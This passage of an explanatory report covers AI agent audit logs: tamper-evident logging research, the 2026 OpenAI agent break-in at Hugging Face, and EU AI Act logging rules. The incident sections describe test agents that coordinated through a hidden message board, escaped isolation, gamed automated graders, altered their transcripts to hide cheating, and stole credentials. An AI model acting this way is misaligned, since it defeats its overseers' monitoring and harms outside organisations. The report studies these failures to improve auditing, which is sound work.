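Zhao also proves that the agent's log can't confirm the claim by itself, however well protected it is. Suppose the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both approved, and logs them. In a second case, it also sends *c* without approval and leaves it out of the log. The log is identical in the two cases, and so are its hashes, signatures and checkpoints. A method that reads only the log must therefore return the same verdict in both, so if it confirms the claim in the first case, it will wrongly confirm it in the second.

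One documented exception disproves the claim, but confirming the claim requires an independent record that would have shown any exception. The mail gateway can provide this record if the record is accurate and the agent has no other way to send email.

Dai and colleagues tested a second record on actual agent runs. Their sandbox kept a ledger of the messages between each harness and its model, outside the harness's control. They then copied the harnesses' records and removed, changed or invented one item in each copy. In the strictest test, they fixed the comparison rules before any of the records existed. The comparison detected 64 of 66 altered copies and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records, though with a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.5%.

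Readers without the ledger did much worse on a separate set of 115 altered records and their originals. Claude Sonnet 5 identified 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 85% but also flagged 42% of the originals. Panels of three people identified 37% and flagged 10% of the originals.

The ledger results are the best evidence here for comparing records, but the researchers planted the alterations and controlled the sandbox. A company that runs the harness and the ledger could alter both.

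### Replaying a stored trace against the rules

Even an intact, complete and accurate log may describe a run that broke the rules. An auditor can check for violations by evaluating the rules again at every step of the stored trace, without running the agent. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) describes C-Trace, a system that does this for four principles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The principles cover consent, the purposes for which a company uses data, the amount of data it uses, and erasure.

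C-Trace turns a conversation into a sequence of events, such as messages, tool calls, consents and erasure requests, and labels each with the kinds of personal data involved and the purpose of using them. The researchers wrote the same policy in three forms. A Python version runs alongside the agent and can block an event. A version in Rego, a language for access policies, lets an auditor check a stored trace with standard software. The third version uses a temporal logic that an independent program, MonPoly, can evaluate.

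The rule on erasure is that once a customer has asked for their data to be erased, no later event may disclose that customer's identity. For a customer *s* and events *i* and *j*,

if event *i* is erasure(*s*) and *j* > *i*, then event *j* does not disclose *s*.

Suppose event 9 is a request to erase the data of alice@example.com, and event 11 is a reply from the agent that contains this address. The rule reports a violation and gives the pair (9, 11) as evidence. To apply the rule during a conversation, the monitor checks each event that mentions a customer to see whether an earlier event erased that customer's data.

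The rule is cruder than the law. It would forbid even a message confirming the deletion if that message repeated the address. The GDPR has exceptions, such as when another law requires a company to keep data, and the researchers leave these for each company to add.

C-Trace keeps every event in its audit log, including blocked ones, so the log may contain the address that the customer wanted erased. If the log is hash-chained, deleting that entry would break the chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this conflict by computing each entry's hash from a fingerprint of the content instead of the content. The company can then erase the content and keep the fingerprint, and the chain still verifies.

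### What agreement between the three versions shows

The Python version and MonPoly gave the same results on all 400 traces in one test, and the Python and Rego versions gave the same results on all 720 in another. This is good evidence that the three versions express the same policy, at least for traces like these. A company could therefore enforce the rules with one version, and an outside auditor could check them with another.

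Agreement among the three versions isn't evidence that the policy matches the law, because the same team wrote all three from its own reading of the GDPR. The versions also use the same event labels, so if the labeling program misses an email address, none of them will report a problem.

Kahani and colleagues measured how much the labels matter. They ran four GPT-4o-mini agents, for a shop, an airline, a clinic and a bank, and told them to carry out requests without objecting, so that any protection would come from the monitor. In attacks that began with prompts from public collections, the agents disclosed an erased customer's identity in 64% to 96% of conversations. Presidio, Microsoft's detector of personal data, made little difference because it examines each message separately. C-Trace stopped every violation, but only with perfect labels. The researchers then removed some of the labels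 at random. The table gives the share of disclosures after erasure that got past the monitor.

| Share of labels removed | Shop | Airline | Clinic | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 2% | 3% | 12% | 0% |
| 25% | 18% | 12% | 20% | 33% |
| 50% | 20% | 16% | 48% | 60% |

The perfect result in the top row mainly confirms that the rules work as written, because the program that counted violations read the same events and policy as the monitor. As a partial check, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini judge 251 of the violations using the text of the law. Its judgments agreed on all the erasure violations but only 71% of the consent violations.

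### What SARC stores and checks

C-Trace's audit log contains the events and the monitor's verdicts. Two other proposals store more, so an auditor can also tell which checks ran and who authorised each action.

In SARC, each log entry contains the action, the state before and after it, the rules evaluated and their results, and the chain of people and agents on whose authority the system acted. Besanson also wrote a program that compares the trace with the specification in four passes. It checks that the system evaluated every applicable rule, did so at a suitable point, and responded to each violation as specified, and that all the people and agents in the chain had at least some authority in common.

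Suppose the purchasing agent places an order for €60,000, which a manager must approve. The first pass fails if the trace contains no evaluation of the approval rule, and the third fails if the rule fired but the system only recorded this. An auditor can run the whole comparison without access to the model or its prompts.

Unlike replay in C-Trace, the passes don't recalculate the results of rules, so the checker could accept the trace even if the gate had misread €60,000 as €6,000. The checker also can't detect an order that is missing from the trace. SARC requires that no action can bypass the checks, but an auditor has to confirm this by inspecting the software. Its eight formal requirements don't include a hash chain or signatures, so a company would have to add those to show that the trace is intact.

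### What Proof of Execution stores and checks

*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) combines tamper evidence, permissions and replay. In its design, a planner proposes actions, a gateway allows or denies them, an effector carries them out and a recorder keeps the log. The gateway applies a contract that states what the agent may do and for how long.

Each log entry contains fingerprints of the contract, the input and the resulting change, a reference to the gateway's decision, the hash of the previous entry and a signature. A validator checks that the contract was in force, that the gateway allowed every recorded change, that no recorded change resulted from a denied request, and that the hashes and signatures are correct. If all these checks pass, the system can issue a signed certificate.

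In one of the paper's examples, an agent that is allowed to look up share prices tries to place a trade, and the gateway refuses. Validation fails if the trace contains a trade that followed from the refused request, but the validator can't detect a trade that went through without being recorded in the trace.

Rhodes and Kang therefore assume a complete trace and describe a design that supports it. Only the effector has the passwords needed to change anything, and it must get the recorder's signed acknowledgement before each change takes effect. Someone with a leaked password could make changes without recording them. If the effector crashes after the acknowledgement but before making the change, the log will contain a change that never happened. Comparing the log with the data store would reveal the false entry.

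"Replay" here means running the task again with stored copies of the web pages and tool results that the agent received, not just evaluating rules on the trace. Rhodes and Kang prove that the rerun will reach the same result if the software always responds to the same inputs in the same way and the log includes every input. The first condition is hard to meet because language models don't always repeat their answers. A successful rerun also can't show that the stored inputs were true. If the recorder saved the wrong share price, the rerun will use it too.

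Their main theorem limits the chance that an attacker can produce a trace that passes validation even though the run broke one of the system's guarantees. If the gateway and recorder are secure, this chance is at most

(a negligible chance of breaking the cryptography) + *ε*₁ + *ε*₂ + *ε*₃,

where *ε*₁ is the chance that a change is missing from the trace, *ε*₂ the chance that an input is missing, and *ε*₃ the chance of a fault in the recorder's clock. These three depend on how well each company runs its systems, and the paper gives no values for them. If a change is missing from 1% of traces, the theorem can't guarantee a failure rate below 1%, however strong the cryptography is.

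### How the two compare, and how well their authors tested them

| | SARC | Proof of Execution |
|---|---|---|
| What a clean result establishes | The trace contains the required checks and responses for each recorded action | The gateway had allowed each recorded change, and nobody has altered the sealed trace |
| Main assumptions | The recorded results are right, and no action is missing | The keys are safe, and no change or input is missing |
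| Main published test | A simulated purchasing task, repeated with 50 random seeds | 10,000 simulated trials for each of two types of attack |

In the simulated purchasing task, SARC's agent broke none of its hard rules, provided the gate could recognise every violation. This result tests the gate more than it tests whether the trace would help an auditor.

Proof of Execution's validator rejected every trace in which the researchers had bypassed the gateway or altered the record, and it accepted every unmodified trace. Rhodes and Kang say this result follows from the design and isn't proof of security. Their prototype ran on one machine and added about 2.7 milliseconds per run. A typical trace took about 1.1 kilobytes, but the stored inputs needed for a rerun can take 10 to 100 times as much space.

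The published evidence for both designs comes from their own authors. Besanson wrote the SARC paper alone, and Rhodes and Kang work at the same company. C-Trace also comes from a single team at one university.

Zhao outlines a more demanding experiment but hasn't run it. The researchers would plant known violations in complete records, then delete entries, remove the independent record or sign a shortened log. They would count how often auditors reached the right verdict, including when the right verdict was that the remaining records were too incomplete to decide.

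## What logs revealed, and when, in the 2026 agent incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's systems had been recording unauthorised activity by its agents for weeks, and some staff had seen it, but OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in only after Hugging Face discovered and announced the attack. In two other incidents that year, an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three outside organisations.

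| Incident | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July 11 to 13 | July 20 | Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16. OpenAI told Hugging Face of its role on July 20 and the public on July 21. |
| OpenAI and Medicare | June 18 | August | The Australian government heard on September 10. |
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | By July 30 | Anthropic announced it on July 30. |

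Better logging helps only when the software didn't record an incident. An incident can also go unnoticed because nobody read the record, or continue because the person who read it didn't act.

In the Medicare case, 84 days passed between the access and the notice to the government. OpenAI took at least 44 days to become aware of the access. The dates don't show whether no record existed or nobody had read it. OpenAI then took another 10 to 40 days to notify the government, depending on when in August it found out. Logging can't explain this second delay, because OpenAI already knew about the access. It may have needed the time to work out what the agent had done, but until the notice, the portal's operators had no reason to search their own records unless they had noticed the access themselves.

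The dates in Anthropic's case support even fewer conclusions. The earliest incident happened three to four months before the announcement, but Anthropic may have known about it for much of that time or very little of it. The Hugging Face attack is far better documented.

### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI described the events in its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August 2026. Many of the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant them to work separately and without internet access, but they shared an internal server that supplied software packages, and from May 12 agents used it to leave messages for one another. People or monitoring tools at OpenAI noticed something wrong at least three times before the attack.

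| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. | The report describes no response. |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced this to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package server as a message board. | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. |
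| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the package server. | OpenAI replaced the server, blocked the known weaknesses and restarted the tests on July 7. |

The June 27 alert, which came two weeks before the attack, is the clearest case of a record that people read and didn't act on. Responders correctly identified its source, but they may have found the alert hard to judge because an agent in a hacking test is supposed to behave somewhat like a hacker.

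On July 5, OpenAI closed the route that the agents had used to control the server. This addressed only part of the problem, but OpenAI believed that it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Responders had found the message board eight days earlier, but the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't know about it or understand its importance. On July 8, agents set up a new message board. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

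Other evidence was in records that nobody had examined. OpenAI stores each agent's actions with its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. After the attack, OpenAI searched these records from millions of past runs and found that cheating had become more common during the training of the model mainly responsible for the attack, and that unauthorised messages between agents had become more serious. The agents had written openly about their attempts to deceive the automated graders. OpenAI already had software that monitored chains of thought, but had used it mostly on internal coding agents, not on research runs like these.

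### How the two companies made the connection

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. Its server first disclosed confidential data at 04:38 UTC on July 11. The attacking agents' last recorded action came about 58 hours later, at 14:14 on July 13, after Hugging Face had cut off their access.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a monitoring system that uses language models to sort security alerts connected several signals and flagged the break-in. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) summarises a later, detailed timeline in which Hugging Face was more critical of its detection. Several security tools had produced signals during the attack, but their priority wasn't raised as it should have been, and nobody put them together while the attack was under way. SANS, a security training organisation, adds that the early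 probes were each too minor to trigger an escalation. Presumably the monitoring system connected the signals late.

On July 17, the day after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attackers had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI didn't yet know that its own agents were responsible.

Two days later, at 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool reported unusual activity on its internal package server. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In the five and a half hours after the alert, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. The alert concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems, separate from the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover its role in the Hugging Face attack.

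While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. On July 20 it asked Hugging Face to replace them, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that this was how OpenAI realised the two companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own evidence. The two companies made the connection by comparing records they had kept separately, as Zhao recommends for auditing an agent.

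### Reading the victim's log

Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers. It used language models to reconstruct the timeline, which it says took hours instead of days. The first models it tried, which ran on other companies' servers, refused to help because the log contained real attack commands and the models' safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers.

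Even a complete log can be hard to read. The agents had encoded much of their traffic, so a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, according to noze. Investigators found the rest after working out the encoding. The log also contained test code that looked like malicious software, as well as the agents' commentary on their own work, and SANS warns investigators to expect a lot of such misleading material.

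Network records ruled out bulk copying from one internal database. Fingerprints of published software packages matched the expected values, so the attackers had not altered the packages.

Reports appear to differ on whether agents changed Hugging Face's source code. According to noze, a review found no unauthorised commits or branches. But OpenAI reports that agents modified a private repository and opened a draft change on a branch that was later deleted. Both could be true if the review examined only what remained after the attack.

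### What outside investigators reconstructed

OpenAI also let three outside researchers examine its records. Two worked for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third worked for Redwood Research, another research organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs how the agents organised the attack.

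The researchers had two main sources. One was a copy of the main message board, with about 1.2 million entries. Agents had split each file they shared into hundreds or thousands of entries. After reassembly, the copy contained about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, plus some items the researchers couldn't classify. The other source was about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs, including the chains of thought.

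By tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, the researchers found that about 1,200 agents had used the board from July 8 to 13 and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They also found that many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so the agents looked for ways to cheat. The agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's automated scorer worked, and only secondarily to find answers. Server logs alone would not have revealed this motive, but the researchers' account of it relies partly on what the agents wrote about themselves.

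The researchers also tested how complete their records were by picking 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts covered only a little over 90% of it because many had gaps. Some gaps arose when an agent's computing environment reset and erased its recent history.

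On their first two visits, the researchers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out this limitation, and OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. The researchers estimated when each action happened and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

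### Altered transcripts

Some transcripts were inaccurate as well as incomplete. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to hide their cheating. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent appeared to run one command while the machine ran another. In one, the command should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST".

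All the alterations investigators found were small, obvious tests, and setting up the deception had left visible traces earlier in the transcript. They also looked for subtler alterations and found none, but couldn't rule them out because a successful one might leave no trace.

OpenAI, by contrast, reports that it observed attempts to manipulate the records of tool use, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two findings may concern different runs. They may also use different standards, because an altered transcript can accurately record the command the model issued and the output it received but still be wrong about what the machine did.

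The copy of the message board that OpenAI made on July 20 has a similar problem. Agents had gained administrator access to the package server by July 19 and could have edited or deleted messages. The researchers think this unlikely, because every attempt they saw had failed and the agents had little reason to try. A fingerprint of the board held by an outside party since July 13 could have settled the question.

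### What the investigation could not settle

The researchers saw no messages from between June 26 and July 6, and only one transcript from before OpenAI switched to a new package server on July 6. OpenAI told them that the switch had erased the first message board, but wrote in its own report that it had preserved the old server's storage. Both statements can be true if the new server started empty, in which case the old messages may still exist.

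They also could not explain why a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on July 12. They suspect that some outside process ended the runs. The attack faded afterwards, so the stop may have limited the damage more than any security measure before Hugging Face cut off access the next day.

Most transcripts were far too long for people to read, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Its mistakes included missing a large amount of data for a graph, inventing differences between two sets of transcripts, and failing to make clear in one summary that an agent's action was malicious. The researchers found no sign that it had lied to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed.

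OpenAI also limited what the investigators examined. It set the period, June 26 to July 13, and agreed seven questions with them, mostly about the agents' behaviour. It could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. They acknowledge making some decisions about the report partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, but they stand by its conclusions.

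The seven questions didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had investigated. OpenAI's own account is therefore the main source on the alerts in May, June and early July and the decisions that followed.

### What the companies changed

The attack took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

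OpenAI has extended its chain-of-thought monitoring to training and evaluation runs of its most advanced models, and aims to cover every run in which a model can use tools. The monitoring covers sequences of activity as well as single actions. OpenAI is also adding sensors to individual machines, setting up decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and recording identity and network activity in the same way across its research systems.

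The rules for responding to an alert may matter more. OpenAI wants its monitoring system to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the default from June 27, when responders confirmed that the activity was real and let it continue. If OpenAI had met both time limits on July 19, it would have paused the tests by about 13:03, more than an hour and a half before the agents read the 956 secrets.

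OpenAI is also writing a protocol that sets out who can stop a run and which behaviour must be reported to more senior staff, including unauthorised coordination between agents. It is building tools to stop a whole category of tests at once, and others to end a test automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but the claim rests on a test in hindsight on a known case. OpenAI doesn't report how often the system raises false alarms, and frequent ones would make the rule about pausing hard to follow. An extra day's warning would have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they had already received one warning two weeks earlier.

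OpenAI also tested a check it already offers customers, in which a second model reviews an agent's riskier tool calls before they run. In preliminary experiments, the check would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each attack run it reviewed. OpenAI had not used this check in the tests that led to the attack.

The plan also includes stronger isolation, which should make it harder for agents to reach the systems that hold the logs. But the plan doesn't mention tamper-evident logs or copies held by an outside party, so a future investigator may again have to judge whether agents with administrator access altered the evidence.

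## What the EU AI Act requires to be logged

The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to rely on what OpenAI's systems had recorded. From December 2027, the EU AI Act requires some AI systems to be able to log events automatically. The Act, adopted in June 2024, doesn't list the events that most of these systems must log.

The logging duty covers only high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product that needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do, or a safety component of one. It is also high-risk if it has a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment or credit assessment, and poses a significant risk.

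The imaginary airline's refund agent is probably not high-risk, because Annex III has no entry for refunds. The logging duty would probably not have covered OpenAI's hacking tests either, since the Act excludes research and testing before a system goes on the market. Self-driving cars come under separate vehicle laws, and the EU plans to add similar requirements to those laws.

### Articles 12, 19 and 26

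The law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces the current text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under Article 12, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may become a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a substantial modification
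- helping the provider, the company that develops the system and puts its name on it, to monitor its performance after sale
- helping the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to monitor its operation

Article 12 specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification systems, such as software that compares faces in camera footage with a watch list. These systems must record at least the start and end of each use, the database they searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. Article 14 requires at least two people to confirm each identification separately before anyone acts on it, though national or EU law can waive this for policing and border control.

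Someone investigating a false match could use these records to find the image and the people who approved the match. But the list doesn't include inputs that produced no match, so an investigator couldn't use the log to work out how often the system failed to recognise someone on the watch list. Leaving these inputs out makes sense because keeping the face of every passer-by would create a huge store of biometric data.

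Article 12 covers what a system must be able to record. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the resulting logs. Each must keep only the logs under its control, for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and at least six months, unless another law, most likely data protection law, sets a different period. Article 18 requires providers to keep the technical documentation for ten years, so an investigator may find a full description of a system's design but no record of the decision in dispute.

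Who controls the logs depends on where the software runs. If the provider runs it on its own servers, the deployer may have few logs to keep. If the system sends requests to another company's language model, that company may hold further records without being the provider or deployer of the high-risk system. Article 25 requires the provider and that company to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply, so the provider would have to secure any necessary records by contract. National authorities can demand logs from the provider under Article 21, but only those the provider controls.

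### When the duties begin

The EU postponed the duties with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III, including recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The recitals, which explain the reasons for the law, attribute the delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities. *Article 12*, on the Act reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu, still gave the new dates in September 2026.

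Many systems will remain exempt after those dates. If a provider sells the first copy of a recruitment program in November 2027, it can continue to sell the same version in 2028 without meeting the logging requirements. Employers that use this version won't have to keep its logs under the Act either. The exemption ends when the provider significantly changes the design, so how long it lasts will depend on which software updates count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

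The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also limit the logging rules in Articles 12 and 19, among other requirements, for products where existing product laws give equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases. Machinery now falls under a separate law, to which the Commission must add requirements that reflect the Act's, including those of Articles 12 and 19.

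### The technical standards

Standards are meant to supply the detail that the Act leaves out. If the EU adopts a standard and lists it in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. Providers may use other methods but must explain how those methods ensure compliance.

The main candidate for a logging standard is ISO/IEC 24970, from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Voting on ISO's draft, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2026), ran from November 2025 to February 2026. In June, ISO listed the standard as in final production, a step that takes up to seven weeks, but StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still listed it as a final draft in September. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's project page, refers to both a 2026 international edition and a final draft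 of the European version. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gave 14 June 2027 as the European publication date, less than six months before the first deadline.

According to its abstract, the standard describes common logging capabilities, requirements and an "information model", which is a shared structure for the recorded data. It is designed for use with a risk management system, so providers will probably still choose many of the events to log, based on the risks they identify. Because the standard covers AI systems of every kind, it is also unlikely to include a detailed list of events for recruitment systems.

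*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) combines this standard with others, including ISO/IEC 42001 on how organisations manage AI, into a checklist. Besides operational logs, it asks for records of software versions, the history of models and datasets, and rules for deleting data. The checklist cites Article 18 for the duty to keep logs, but that duty is in Article 19. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds that papers on agent security often confuse Articles 12 and 13, so engineers should check such lists against the Act.

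### A system that screens job applicants

Suppose an employer buys a program that scores job applications from 0 to 100 and rejects those below 50 unless a recruiter intervenes. The program is almost certainly high-risk. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, such as converting every CV to the same layout, but the exemption never applies to systems that profile people, which includes scoring applicants on how well they are likely to do a job.

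An employer could also become a provider by accident. If it sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants, it may have changed its intended purpose in a way that makes the chatbot high-risk. Article 25 then gives the employer the provider's duties, including making sure the system can log events.

The provider of the screening program has to derive its list of events from the three purposes in Article 12. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, suggests logging each use of the model with its context, which helps to find inputs that cause bad results and to detect gradual changes in performance. It also recommends giving each dataset a unique identifier. A plausible list for the screening program would be:

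| Event or data | Why record it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end of each use | To reconstruct the order of events | Listed in Article 12 for biometric systems only |
| The application as the program read it | To find missing or misread information | Judgement; the biometric list covers only inputs that led to a match |
| The score and any reasons given | To detect errors and unequal treatment | Judgement |
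| The version of the model and its instructions | To find out whether an update changed the results | Judgement; on the 2025 checklist |
| Changes to the cut-off score | To explain why similar applicants got different results | Judgement |
| Errors, such as an unreadable file | To find applicants rejected for technical reasons | Judgement |
| The recruiter who reviewed the case, and the decision | To establish whether a person could and did intervene | Reviewer's identity listed for biometric systems only |
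| Later outcomes, such as hiring or a complaint | To measure how well the program works | Judgement; may be part of monitoring under Article 72 |

The Act doesn't list any of these for recruitment. ISO/IEC 24970 may make some of them standard practice, but it won't remove the need to choose which to log.

How long logs are kept matters as much as what they contain. Suppose the program gives an applicant 46 points on 1 March 2028 and rejects her, and she complains on 1 October. If the employer and provider keep logs for only six months, they may have deleted the record of her score a month earlier. She could argue that six months was not "appropriate to the intended purpose" of a recruitment system, since applicants may need longer to discover a problem. The employer could reply that data protection law discourages it from keeping personal data longer than necessary. The Act gives no specific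 retention period for recruitment.

### Alteration, accuracy and review

None of the three logging articles requires tamper-evident logs. Article 15, on cybersecurity, requires systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. An intruder who edits only an old log entry changes none of these, and a provider that edits its own log is not a third party. A regulator might argue that a log anyone can secretly rewrite doesn't make a system traceable, as Article 12 requires, but no court has ruled on this because the duty hasn't taken effect. For systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises, the Act allows fines for giving the office misleading information. These fines may discourage tampering, but they don't help anyone detect it.

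The Act also doesn't require anyone to compare the log with an independent record, such as the mail server's list of rejection emails. The closest duty is in Article 72, which requires providers to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. This could include comparing scores with how well new employees did their jobs. But the comparison would leave out rejected applicants, because the employer never finds out how they would have performed.

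Several articles require review or monitoring, but none sets an interval for reading the logs. Article 9 requires providers to review their risk management regularly. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to monitor it and detect anomalies. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, so a provider could set a schedule by telling employers to examine a sample of rejections every week. If the instructions give no interval, the employer decides how often to read the logs.

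Deployers must also report a serious incident immediately, but only once they have identified it. This duty would do little to prevent the slow detection seen in 2026, when warnings went unread or staff failed to act on them.

### For and against a general duty

A general duty can cover systems as different as medical devices and recruitment programs, which need different logs, while a detailed list in the Act could soon be out of date. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes the Act as prescribing outcomes, such as traceability and oversight, rather than a technical design. The EU used a similar argument in 2026 when it decided not to impose a compulsory template for post-market monitoring plans. According to the recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union, this gives providers more freedom to fit their monitoring to their own organisations. The Commission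 must still publish guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

The log also doesn't have to contain everything, because an investigator could use other records too. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes the Act's recital 71, which treats logs as one part of a larger record that includes documentation of a system's limitations, training and testing. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) argues that the Act's duties on logs, documents and incident reports create the conditions for investigating AI failures properly, but notes that the Act doesn't define a way to prove which version of a model was running. If the supplier has updated the screening program's language model since March, an investigator in October may be unable to repeat the applicant's assessment.

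Critics argue that a company can comply with a general duty and still produce a log of little use. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* finds that the usual records of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough when people and AI systems work together, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. The screening program's log might show that a recruiter opened a rejected application and confirmed the rejection two seconds later. The timing suggests a careless review, but the log can't show whether the recruiter knew she was allowed to overrule the score.

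*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty but can't support a finding about human oversight unless it shows what each event meant and how the events were connected. An entry that reads "user 17 confirmed" is of little help if nothing links the click to a particular applicant or shows what authority user 17 had. The paper therefore finds a stronger basis for richer records in Article 14, on human oversight, than in Article 12.

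The problem grows when several agents share a decision. One agent might extract an applicant's skills, another compare them with the job description and a third produce the ranking. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that no single log then contains the whole decision. It proposes a common trace format to connect the agents' records, but leaves the formal specification to future work.

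These objections count more against the lack of a minimum list than against a general duty. Article 12 already combines a general duty with a minimum list for biometric systems. The EU could do the same for recruitment by requiring, for example, logs of the application as the program read it, the model version, the score, the cut-off and the reviewer's decision. These records would let an investigator establish which program rejected the applicant, on what information, and whether a person had reviewed the result, though not what the recruiter was thinking.
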